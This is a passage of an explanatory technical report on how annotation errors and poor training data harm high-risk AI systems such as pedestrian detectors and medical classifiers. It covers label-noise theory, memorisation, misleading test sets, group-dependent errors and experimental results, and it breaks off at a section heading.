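# How annotation errors and poor training data cause harm in high-risk AI systems

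## What annotation errors are and how they can lead to harm

Most artificial intelligence systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many examples come with an answer attached, such as that a patch of an image is a pedestrian, that a scan shows a tumour, or that response A is better than response B. Engineers call this answer a label or an annotation. An annotation error is a label that is wrong, missing or imprecise by the dataset's own standard. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition for the car industry but also includes inconsistent labels.

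Annotation errors matter most in high-risk systems. In the ordinary sense, a system is high-risk if its failure can injure people or deny them rights, care, work, credit or liberty (the European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition). A program that looks for tumours or decides who receives a benefit is high-risk, while one that sorts songs by genre is not. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual engineering formula for risk, which multiplies exposure (how often a situation comes up) by severity. A very rare mistake that kills somebody can therefore matter as much as a less severe one that happens every day.

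### How a model learns from labels

In supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as an image, with the label y that somebody recorded for it. Training uses only the recorded label, which can differ from the correct answer, so *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) writes the correct answer separately as y_true.

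For each input, the model assigns a confidence to every possible answer. A loss function measures the gap between those confidences and the label, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the total loss. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose a model is 90% confident that an image patch shows a pedestrian, and it does. If the label is right, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the annotator missed the pedestrian, the patch counts as background, to which the model gave the other 10%, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The loss is then about twenty times as high for the same correct answer, and the next adjustment pushes the model away from that answer. One such error changes very little, but thousands may add up if they push the model in the same direction, or cancel out if they don't.

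This loss, also known as cross-entropy, weights all examples equally unless the developers set different weights. Abrecht and colleagues point out that it does not account for which confusions are dangerous, so mistaking a person for a piece of road can increase the loss by no more than mistaking a bus for a truck.

Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set to find out how well the model works on new cases. The people who labelled the training data usually label the test set too, following the same instructions. A test score measures the model's agreement with those labels, so it measures correctness only as far as the labels are correct. Poor test labels can make a model look better or worse than it is.

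Labels come from many sources. Crowd workers, paid by the task, produce a large share, and specialists such as radiologists label material that takes training to interpret. Software also produces labels. Chibane and colleagues describe datasets that developers scraped from the web or labelled with hand-written rules, one of which marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. Institutions can also supply labels unintentionally, when a developer uses an old arrest record or hospital bill as the answer to be predicted. In the car industry, a carmaker's requirements pass through its suppliers before reaching the annotators, and a university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by then.

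### Five faults in training data

Random annotation errors occur regardless of what an example contains. CoNLL, a set of texts in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations, contains many of them. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) attributes these errors to lapses of attention because they show no discernible pattern.

Annotators of the same dataset also often marked sports teams as places. This is a systematic error, meaning that it recurs in the same kind of example, so a model can learn it as a rule. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out such errors, because people who follow the same mistaken instruction will make the same mistake. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation error can bias conclusions even where agreement and measured accuracy are high.

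Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains why, using measurements that software collects from scientific papers. When several independent sources report the same quantity, a random error can be detected because the correct values outnumber it. A systematic error repeats, and in places it can outnumber the correct values. A purely statistical check then cannot distinguish it from the truth, so the checker needs knowledge from outside the data. The same reasoning applies to labels.

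A proxy label can be recorded accurately and still misrepresent the concept it stands for. For example, if a developer uses the cost of care, taken from accurate hospital bills, as a measure of illness, a very ill person who receives little care is labeled healthy. An auditor who compared the labels with the billing records would find no errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes many fairness failures to this kind of mismatch between a concept, such as "risk" or "merit", and what is actually measured.

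A coverage gap is a kind of case that the system will meet in use but that is absent or rare in its training data. Riders of electric scooters are missing from many driving datasets, according to Abrecht and colleagues, and a detector that has never trained on one will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. This can happen even if every label in the dataset is correct. But coverage gaps can be hard to distinguish from annotation errors. One supplier's head of research told Saeeda and colleagues about a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. Annotators using that list could not label a tram correctly.

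The last of the five is annotator disagreement that is not an error. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Grammatically, either the bird or the cage could be what talks, so two careful annotators may label the sentence's meaning differently. Developers go wrong when they treat one reading as a mistake and delete it, usually by majority vote.

Chew and colleagues separate these sources of variation with a model from measurement theory. An observed label equals the true label plus an error with three parts: β for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the annotator's stable habits, and σ for passing circumstances such as tiredness. In their illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times it comes up, which is an example of ρ. Another annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then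 rejects it the next time, which is an example of σ. Giving the same person the same item twice helps to distinguish ρ from σ. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, a second version of the model lets the true label differ from person to person, so it treats some of the apparent error as a difference of view.

### From a label to a harm

A wrong label leads to injury only if several other things happen. The model must learn from the label, testing must fail to reveal the fault, an organisation must deploy the system, and a person or an automatic control must act on the output. Car engineers work with a similar scheme from the safety standard ISO 21448, which Abrecht and colleagues apply to neural networks. In their version, a problem such as poor labelling leaves a weakness in the network, a triggering condition on the road causes the weakness to produce a wrong output, and that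 output may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Including the triggering condition is useful because a weakness can have no effect for years if that condition doesn't occur.

The KAIST dataset contains 95,328 pairs of colour and thermal images, taken from a car, for building pedestrian detectors that also work in the dark. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) relabelled 7,601 of its training images in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation*. They found people whom the annotators had left as background, boxes far larger than the person inside, and frames in which the colour and thermal images did not line up. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 228 unlabelled pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, another driving dataset.

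During training, an object detector proposes many regions of an image and compares each with the annotators' boxes. It counts any region that does not sufficiently overlap a box as background, so leaving a pedestrian unlabelled trains it to treat that pedestrian as background. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage by deleting boxes at random from a set of everyday photographs. The detector's average precision (a score out of 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms) fell only from 81.3 to 76.8 with 30% of the boxes gone, but to 69.1 with half of them gone. The detector still ranked unlabelled objects above empty background, but its confidence dropped, which could be serious in a car whose software ignores detections below a fixed confidence threshold.

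The small drop may understate the harm from real omissions, because Wu and colleagues deleted labels at random, while real annotators miss some kinds of objects more often than others. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets and found that the missing objects were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together. A model could learn from such omissions to treat small, half-hidden figures as background.

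In the KAIST case, the wrong labels clearly affected the model. When Li and colleagues trained their detector on the corrected labels, its miss rate (the share of pedestrians it fails to find, averaged over several levels of false alarm) fell from 11.6% to about 7.5%. The miss rate fell by 24% on daytime images and by 56% on night-time ones. Most of the night-time improvement came from tightening loose boxes, and a smaller part came from adding pedestrians who had not been labelled.

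Testing with the original test labels would not have caught this, because they had similar faults. Li and colleagues used a corrected test set from another group, after earlier work had shown that the miss rate differed by more than 15% between the two versions. Faulty test labels can even give the worse detector a better score. *Anchor-free Small-scale Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2020) shows KAIST frames in which a detector finds a distant pedestrian one frame before the label begins. The test counts that detection as a false alarm but does not penalize a detector that misses the person in that frame.

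Penquitt and colleagues show how much a detector's score can depend on the labels used to test it. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels but 27.3 against the completed ones. The score fell partly because the labeling rules changed, and the new labels also cover areas that the original annotators had marked "don't care". Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues think it had probably been marked wrong for detecting real objects that were missing from the original labels.

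KAIST is a research dataset, so the rest of the case is hypothetical. Suppose a manufacturer sees a good test score and puts the detector into a car. If it approves the car only for daylight, the detector's weakness at night may never show, but on city streets approved for use at all hours, a dimly lit pedestrian can trigger a failure.

Even then, one missed detection seldom causes a crash, because tracking software keeps a record of a detected object for a while. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a collision. If the misses are independent and each has a 10% chance, the odds of fourteen in a row are one in a hundred trillion. Such a run is much more likely if the detector has learned to treat that kind of object as background, since it can then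 miss the same object in frame after frame.

In other fields, a person makes the final decision, such as a doctor reading a scan or an official deciding a claim, and may notice the mistake or accept it. Luck can also prevent harm. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign, but the car still stops if that sign also requires a stop.

### When bad data is a root cause

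Bad data is a root cause of a harm only if better data would have prevented the harm and someone could have supplied that data.

The first condition is a standard test in accident investigation. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) tells investigators to ask whether correcting each candidate cause would have prevented the outcome, and to remove it from the list of causes if not. For the second condition, *Root Cause Analysis for Beginners* (Rooney and Vanden Heuvel, 2004) limits root causes to those that investigators can reasonably identify and management can remedy. A contributing cause made the harm more likely or worse, but removing it alone would not have prevented the harm.

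Suppose the car in the example hits a pedestrian at night, and investigators find many unlabelled people in the training images. They could correct the labels, retrain the detector and run it on the recorded scene. If it now finds the pedestrian in time to brake, the first condition holds. The second would be easy to meet, since Li and colleagues relabelled thousands of such images for a single research paper. If the retrained detector still finds the pedestrian too late, the labels were at most a contributing cause. The electric scooter is a harder case, because a developer could not have included photographs of scooters in traffic before they reached the streets. Once scooters were common, a developer could have added them.

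Often the evidence will not show whether bad data caused a particular failure. A 56% cut in night-time error is an average, so investigators cannot use it to tell which misses better labels would have prevented. NASA lets investigators call a cause "probable" when there is more evidence for it than against it, and that may be the strongest conclusion they can reach about data.

NASA also tells investigators to keep asking why. In its example, a fuse blows because of a short circuit, which is traced back to the root cause, a maintenance budget that was too small. By that standard, a wrong label is often only an intermediate cause, and the root cause is a decision not to pay for a second check of the labels. NASA adds that an accident typically has several root causes. An unlit street or a disabled emergency brake might pass the same test as the labels, and *A review of accident models and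 incident analysis techniques* warns against searching for a single cause, which it calls "root cause seduction".

Theory and experiments can show how much bad labels can change what a model does. Audits count the wrong labels in real datasets, and interviews explain how the errors got there. Case reports and incident records document harm to people, but the data behind it is often unavailable.

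## Theory: when wrong labels mislead a model and when they cancel out

Whether wrong labels mislead a model or cancel out depends more on which examples they affect than on how many there are. Statisticians describe the pattern of errors with a noise transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of each true class receives each possible label. They can use it to work out what a model should learn from faulty labels before training one.

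### The noise transition matrix

Suppose annotators sort image patches into pedestrians and background. They overlook 40% of the pedestrians but never mark a pedestrian where there is none. The matrix is then:

| True class | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "background" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Background | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the numbers on the diagonal are the chances of a correct label.

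Chibane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of annotation error. Errors are "completely at random" if they depend on neither the true class nor the content of the example, as when an annotator's finger slips. They are "at random" if they depend only on the true class, as when annotators are equally likely to overlook any pedestrian. They are "not at random" if they also depend on the content of the example, as when annotators overlook distant pedestrians more often than near ones. In this last case, each example x needs its own matrix.

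These names are confusing because errors "at random" in this sense still recur systematically in the same class. "Class-dependent" and "example-dependent" are clearer terms for errors that are not completely at random.

### How errors move the decision point

Many examples cannot be classified with certainty. Of ten image patches with the same kind of blurred shape, seven might show a pedestrian and three a signpost. Let h(x) be the probability that an example x is truly positive (here, a pedestrian), given the information available to the model. Let r1 be the share of positives that annotators label negative, and r0 the share of negatives that they label positive.

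An example can get a positive label in two ways. It may be positive and correctly labelled, which has probability (1 − r1)h(x), or negative and wrongly labelled, which has probability r0(1 − h(x)). Adding the two gives:

P(labelled positive | x) = (1 − r1)h(x) + r0(1 − h(x)) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)h(x)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) contains the same derivation. A model trained on enough of the recorded labels learns this probability instead of h(x). Classifiers usually output "positive" when the learned probability is above 50%, so labeling errors matter if they change the value of h(x) at which the learned probability crosses 50%.

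When r0 = r1 = 0.2, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6h, which reaches 50% when h is 0.5. The model therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels, even though a fifth of its labels are wrong. Only its confidence changes, so an object that is certainly a pedestrian now gets 80% instead of 100%.

The annotators in the table have r1 = 0.4 and r0 = 0, so the formula becomes 0.6h, which passes 50% only when h is above 0.83. If 10% of the patches show pedestrians, just 4% of all labels are wrong. But the model learns a probability of 48% for a patch with an 80% chance of showing a pedestrian, and classifies it as background. These annotators made a fifth as many errors as in the previous case but did more damage, because all their errors were in the same direction, from pedestrian to background.

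Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) quote an older result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that if both error rates are below one half, the error of the best possible classifier grows by at most a factor of 1 + 2|r1 − r0| / (1 − 2 max(r0, r1)). For the annotators in the table, the factor is 5. This worst case occurs for patches with h just below 0.83, where "background" is wrong 83% of the time and "pedestrian" would be wrong 17% of the time. Class-dependent errors of this size do their harm among uncertain cases like these. Clear cases are safe, because a patch that certainly shows a pedestrian is still labelled "pedestrian" 60% of the time.

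*Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a model trained on noisy labels makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels if it has the right threshold, so the repair is simple in principle. The formula in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) gives this threshold as (1 − r1 + r0)/2, which is 30% for the annotators in the table.

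However, the developer has to know r0 and r1 to use it, and Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that a developer cannot work them out from the noisy data without further assumptions. Suppose annotators marked 60% of a certain kind of patch as pedestrians. Perhaps all of those patches show pedestrians and the annotators missed 40% of them, or only 60% do and the annotators missed none. The recorded labels would be the same in both cases, but the developer could tell which is true from a sample with trustworthy labels.

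Many high-risk systems should not use a 50% threshold. A developer who considers a missed pedestrian nine times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever h is above 10%. At such thresholds, even balanced label errors lead to wrong decisions. With r0 = r1 = 0.2, the learned probability always stays between 20% and 80%. A model with a 10% threshold would therefore classify every patch as a pedestrian, and a car that brakes only at 90% confidence would never brake. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on systems that must keep one kind of error below a fixed limit. Ignoring the wrong labels made those systems too cautious about that error, so they made more errors of the other kind.

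Class-dependent errors don't change the ranking of examples from least to most likely positive as long as r0 + r1 is below 1, because the learned probability then rises whenever h rises. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a similar result for a broad class of errors that also depend on the example. A program that only sorts scans so that a radiologist reads the most suspicious first may therefore still work despite label errors that would make a program with a fixed cut-off misclassify scans.

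### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

With more than two classes, errors are symmetric if every example has the same chance α of a wrong label and all the wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes, the correct label appears with probability 1 − α and each wrong one with probability α/(K − 1). The correct label stays the most common as long as α is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, the correct label still appears 20% of the time, and each of the nine wrong ones appears about 9% of the time.

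Priebe and colleagues prove that below this limit, a classifier trained on the noisy labels approaches the best possible accuracy without any correction. The proof assumes unlimited data and a consistent learner, meaning one whose estimated probabilities converge on the real frequencies of the labels as the dataset grows.

Because real datasets are finite, heavy noise can greatly increase a model's error. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this effect using relative signal strength, which is the right answer's lead over the other answers in the noisy labels divided by its lead in the true probabilities. In the ten-class example, the right answer was certain, and noise cut its lead from 100 percentage points to 11, so the signal strength is about one ninth. In the paper's worst-case bound, the avoidable error is proportional to 1/(signal strength × √n), where n is the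 number of examples. Keeping that error the same with a ninth of the signal would take about 81 times as many examples.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that symmetric errors are the only kind that is harmless for every problem. If annotators favour one wrong class even slightly, some problems will include examples where two classes are so nearly tied that the extra labels make the wrong one more common. A weaker condition is enough when the classes never overlap, so that each example has one certain answer. The correct label must then remain the most common one for every example, but the errors may otherwise depend on the example in any way.

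Where the most common label is wrong, no learner can recover the right answer from the labels alone. Zhu and colleagues show that if this happens for a share ε of examples, the extra error with K classes is at least ε(K − 1)/K in the worst case. For two classes, that means doing no better than a coin toss on those examples. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) similarly find that, for two classes, a loss proportional to the average noise rate is unavoidable unless the developer has some clean samples or can make strong assumptions about the data.

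In the pedestrian example so far, the annotators' misses were spread evenly, and most patches with a clear pedestrian still carried the right label. If the annotators instead label every pedestrian in daylight and miss every one in poor light, and 40% of the pedestrians are in poor light, r1 is still 0.4 overall and 4% of the labels are still wrong. In poor light, however, r1 is 1 and the formula gives zero whatever the value of h. The model learns that dark patches never show pedestrians, and no change of threshold will make it detect pedestrians there. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes this point in general terms, with a formula in which the error rates vary from one example to the next.

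Errors that depend on the example are not always this harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that if the error rate varies between examples but is the same for both classes, a consistent learner still reaches the best possible classifier. For example, if annotators working in poor light mislabeled pedestrians as background 30% of the time, and background as pedestrians equally often, the decision point would stay at 50% in the dark as well as in daylight. Errors are dangerous when they are concentrated in one kind of example and mostly mislabel one class as the other.

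Real errors do not fit the symmetric model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that human checks found mainly systematic errors in common benchmark datasets. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In nine classes, the errors depended on the photograph and not just on its class. Chew and colleagues think researchers often assume that errors are random or class-dependent because they understand so little about how real errors arise.

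It is less certain how far real errors depart from the model. In the noisiest version of the CIFAR-10 labels, 40% are wrong, yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label for each image is wrong for no more than 4% of the images. This result may not carry over to driving data, because Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators there mostly missed objects that are hard to see.

### Memorisation

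The theorem's other weak point is its assumption of a consistent learner. A large neural network has enough adjustable parameters to memorise its training data, which means reproducing each label individually, including the wrong ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made the problem famous by showing that standard image networks could fit completely random labels perfectly, with no change to the usual training settings. A network trained this way does no better than chance on new images.

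A network usually memorises wrong labels late in training. Early on, the correct labels of similar images push its parameters in much the same direction, while random errors push them in many different directions, so the network learns the common pattern first. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and further training can reduce it only by fitting those labels one at a time.

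In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed this process on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing 20% of the training labels to random wrong digits. After five passes through the data, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. Its accuracy on new images, measured with correct labels, peaked at 97.3% at about that time. After 200 passes, the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images had dropped to 85.5%. With 80% of the labels wrong, accuracy peaked at 86.3% and ended at 20.0%. The peak fits the theorem's prediction that a model can learn from mostly wrong labels, but the later drop shows that the result also depends heavily on the learner.

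Language models learn in the same order. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models were trained on addition problems, some of them with wrong answers. The models first gave the correct sum even for those problems, and later memorised the wrong answers.

Developers can exploit this order by stopping training early. They can also limit what the noisy labels influence. Zhu and colleagues did this by training only a simple classifier on image features that a large network had learned without labels. With the set of CIFAR-10 labels in which 40% are wrong, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy.

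Stopping early is much less useful against systematic errors, because the network can learn them as part of the common pattern. In another set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels in each class to the next class. After a single pass, the network put about 19% of the images in that next class, whether or not their own labels had been changed.

The usual order does not always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) and found that the networks memorised wrong labels slightly faster than they learned correct ones. They saw the same on MNIST. In both cases they computed each weight update from the whole dataset, whereas developers normally use small batches. The arithmetic networks had still learned the rule, but the memorised errors masked it in their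 output. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu could extract the rule by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, and the stripped-down network was almost always right.

### How a test set can hide the fault

Random errors in a test set make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model with two possible answers is right 95% of the time, and 5% of the test labels are flipped at random. The model agrees with the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05), so its measured accuracy is 90.5%. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the true 95% from the measured score. Because the flips lower every model's score in a similar way, a better model still scores higher, given enough test examples.

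This changes when the label errors and the model's errors fall on the same examples. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a formula for flips that are equally likely in both directions. For two classes it is:

measured error = η + (1 − 2η)R + 2 Cov

Here η is the average flip rate, R is the model's true error rate, and Cov is the covariance between the flip rate and the model's chance of being right. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the formula gives the 9.5% error in the example above. If the labels tend to be wrong where the model is wrong, the covariance is negative and the measured error falls.

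Suppose, as an extreme case, that annotators miss every pedestrian in poor light. In a test set of 10,000 patches, 1,000 show pedestrians, 400 of them in poor light, so the annotators mark only 600. A model that has learned to copy them finds the same 600 and scores 100%, although it misses 40% of the real pedestrians. A model that finds all 1,000 scores 96%, because the test counts the 400 in poor light as false alarms. A developer who trusts the test would therefore choose the first model.

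Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that realistic human errors in both training and test labels could make a model's measured performance rise while its true performance fell. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) shows that the error in a fraud model's measured false-alarm rate depends on how closely the label errors correlate with the model's scores.

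Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the older test detects only half of all infections. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test's measured detection rate equals its true rate of 80%. If their misses are moderately correlated (0.4), the measured rate is 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a general tendency for independent errors in the reference to lead to underestimates of accuracy, and for strongly shared errors to lead to overestimates.

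Annotators and a model are likely to share errors when they work from the same image, because both lack whatever the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, therefore distinguishes whether a reference is independent from whether it is accurate. A three-dimensional scan read by someone who has not seen the X-ray is an independent reference, although such scans also miss about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples reveal. Labels drawn on the X-ray itself can be used to test whether a model finds what experts see there, but they are not enough to test whether it finds the disease. By the same reasoning, a thermal camera or a laser scanner could help check pedestrian labels drawn on dark photographs.

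### Errors that are more frequent for one group

The two-class formula also covers errors that affect one group more than another, because x can include group membership. Suppose doctors overlook a disease in 40% of the women who have it and in none of the men, and never diagnose it in anyone who doesn't have it. A model that can tell women's records from men's will learn 0.6h for women and h for men. With a 50% threshold, it flags a man whose chance of having the disease is 70% but not a woman with the same chance. In an audit against the doctors' diagnoses, the model's probabilities would appear accurate for both groups.

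Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study what happens when developers try to make such a model fair. A common method is to require the same detection rate (the share of positives found) and the same false-alarm rate in each group. Measured against noisy labels, the requirement can be met while the true rates differ. Wang and colleagues derive the gap between the true detection rates:

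gap = |measured detection rate − measured false-alarm rate| × |difference in the share of positives overlooked|

For example, suppose a model flags 90% of patients labelled sick and 10% of patients labelled healthy, among both women and men, and doctors overlook 30% of women's cases and 10% of men's. The model then detects 66% of women's true cases and 82% of men's, a gap of 16 points. The gap is larger for a model that fits the noisy labels more closely, and it disappears if the doctors' error rates are the same for both groups.

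The formula makes the strong assumption that the model's output depends on a patient's true condition only through the recorded label. This is roughly right for a model that reproduces the doctors' errors. If the doctors miss women's cases at random and the model does not repeat those misses, its measured detection rate is correct for women too, as in the typhoid example with independent misses. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the model has learned the errors, which we can't tell from the error rates alone.

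Enforcing fairness on noisy labels can also hurt the people whose labels are correct. In a small example by Wang and colleagues, group A has perfect labels and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A model required to have equal detection rates on the recorded labels finds half of the recorded positives in each group, but this amounts to half of A's actual positives and two-thirds of B's. Without the requirement, the same kind of model would have found all of A's actual positives and two-thirds of B's, so the requirement halved group A's detections without increasing group B's.

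They saw a similar effect in Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict income, after flipping 30% of the women's labels. Requiring equal detection rates raised the false-alarm rate from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, whose labels they had not changed.

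## Experiments on image and driving models

To measure how wrong labels affect a model, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, change a known share of them, train a model on the result and test it against labels they left unchanged. Some instead compare a model trained on a dataset's original, faulty labels with one trained on corrected labels. Because little else differs between the models being compared, these experiments give direct evidence that wrong labels make a model's output worse.

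### Training on mostly wrong labels

In the best-known experiment of this kind, wrong labels seemed almost harmless. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took correctly labelled images and added examples with random labels. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11% of the labels were correct, while each wrong digit made up just under 10% of the labels. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, with five random labels per correct one, the network's top five guesses still included the right answer for 70% of images.

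Rolnick and colleagues' explanation is that the random labels roughly cancel out within each small batch of examples (128 in most of these runs) that the network uses to compute an adjustment. They checked this by simulating an infinitely large batch, in which the labels cancel perfectly, and found that adding more random labels no longer reduced accuracy.

Noisier labels required much more data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels, that is 22,000 examples in the first case and 510,000 in the second, or 23 times as many. Between the two cases, the correct label's lead over the others shrank by a factor of 4.6, whose square is about 21, so the result roughly fits the square law in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

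Other experiments support the view that annotation errors tend to cancel out. *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023) reports that halving the errors in hand-drawn outlines of objects improved models little compared with doubling the number of images. When Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digit labels more common than others, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. A developer who can collect images cheaply, and whose annotators err roughly at random, may do better to collect more images than to check the labels.

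Developers of high-risk systems can seldom count on either condition. A hospital can't easily collect 23 times as many scans of a rare disease. Rolnick and colleagues also added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, whereas an annotator's mistake uses up an example that could have had a correct label. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones, and that clean labels always worked better for the same amount of data. Their wrong labels also never depended on what an individual image looked like.

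### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) used PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They used two versions of the labels. One had random errors. In the other, the wrong label was usually a class that the image resembled, according to a network they had trained on clean images.

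| Wrong labels | Kind of error | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| 20% | Look-alike class | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50% | Random | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| 50% | Look-alike class | 76.6% | 56.5% |

At a 20% error rate, it made almost no difference whether the errors were random or look-alike, but at 50% the look-alike errors lowered the best accuracy by 17 points. This fits the theory, because look-alike errors at that rate can make one wrong class as common as the correct one, while random errors are spread over eight wrong classes.

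The low figures at the end of training come from memorisation, which a developer can avoid by stopping early. Ma and colleagues showed that this works even without clean labels. When half the labels were randomly wrong, stopping when accuracy peaked on a separate set of equally noisy labels gave 93.0% accuracy. With look-alike errors it gave only 76.3%, because the network's accuracy never rose much higher during training. DivideMix, a training method that replaces suspect labels with the model's own predictions, raised the best accuracy in that case to 92.3%. But Ma and colleagues found that such methods lose much of their benefit when errors are very common or come from real clinical labelling.

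Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020) made a similar comparison for object detection in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*. They trained detectors on thermal video of flying drones after removing, adding or moving some of the annotators' boxes. A drone counted as missed unless the overlap between the detector's box and the annotated box was more than half of their combined area. The table gives the share of drones missed, first at the usual confidence threshold of 0.5 and then at the threshold that gives each detector 2.4 false alarms a minute.

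| Training labels | Missed at threshold 0.5 | False alarms per minute at 0.5 | Missed at equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 2.4 | 2.5% |
| 25% of boxes missing, at random | 5.9% | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| 25% missing, in consecutive frames | 16.8% | 1.0 | 9.2% |
| 50% missing, in consecutive frames | 65.3% | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| Extra boxes in 25% of frames | 2.2% | 9.7 | 5.9% |
| Boxes shifted by about 1.5 pixels | 9.2% | 2.2 | 7.6% |
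| Boxes shifted by about 10% of the drone's size | 70.1% | 1.1 | 12.2% |

Randomly missing boxes mostly lowered the detector's confidence, and lowering the confidence threshold repaired nearly all of the damage. The formula for the corrected threshold gives 0.375 when annotators miss a quarter of the objects at random, and Koksal and colleagues found 0.40 by experiment.

Removing the same proportion of boxes, a quarter, in blocks of consecutive frames more than tripled the misses, even with the threshold adjusted. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so after a random deletion the detector can usually still learn from a labelled near-copy, but a block of deletions can remove every labelled view of a drone in a certain pose. Koksal and colleagues consider blocks more realistic, because people and tracking software tend to lose an object for several frames at a time, for instance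 when something hides it. They placed their blocks at fixed intervals, whether or not the drone was hard to see, so real omissions could do more harm.

The effect was smaller on KITTI, the driving dataset. Koksal and colleagues quote results by Simon Chadwick and Paul Newman in which a detector's average precision fell from 62.9 to 59.3 with a quarter of the boxes missing, and to 51.8 with half missing. Koksal's team thinks the effect is larger for drones because such small targets are already hard to detect.

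Errors can also matter more because of how developers choose their examples. In active learning, a program picks the images that would teach the model most, often those the model is least sure about, and sends only those to the annotators. This saves work when the annotators are accurate. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, found that with a moderate rate of random errors, active learning can do worse than picking images at random, because the chosen images strongly influence the boundary the model learns between classes.

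### Misplaced boxes and wrong classes

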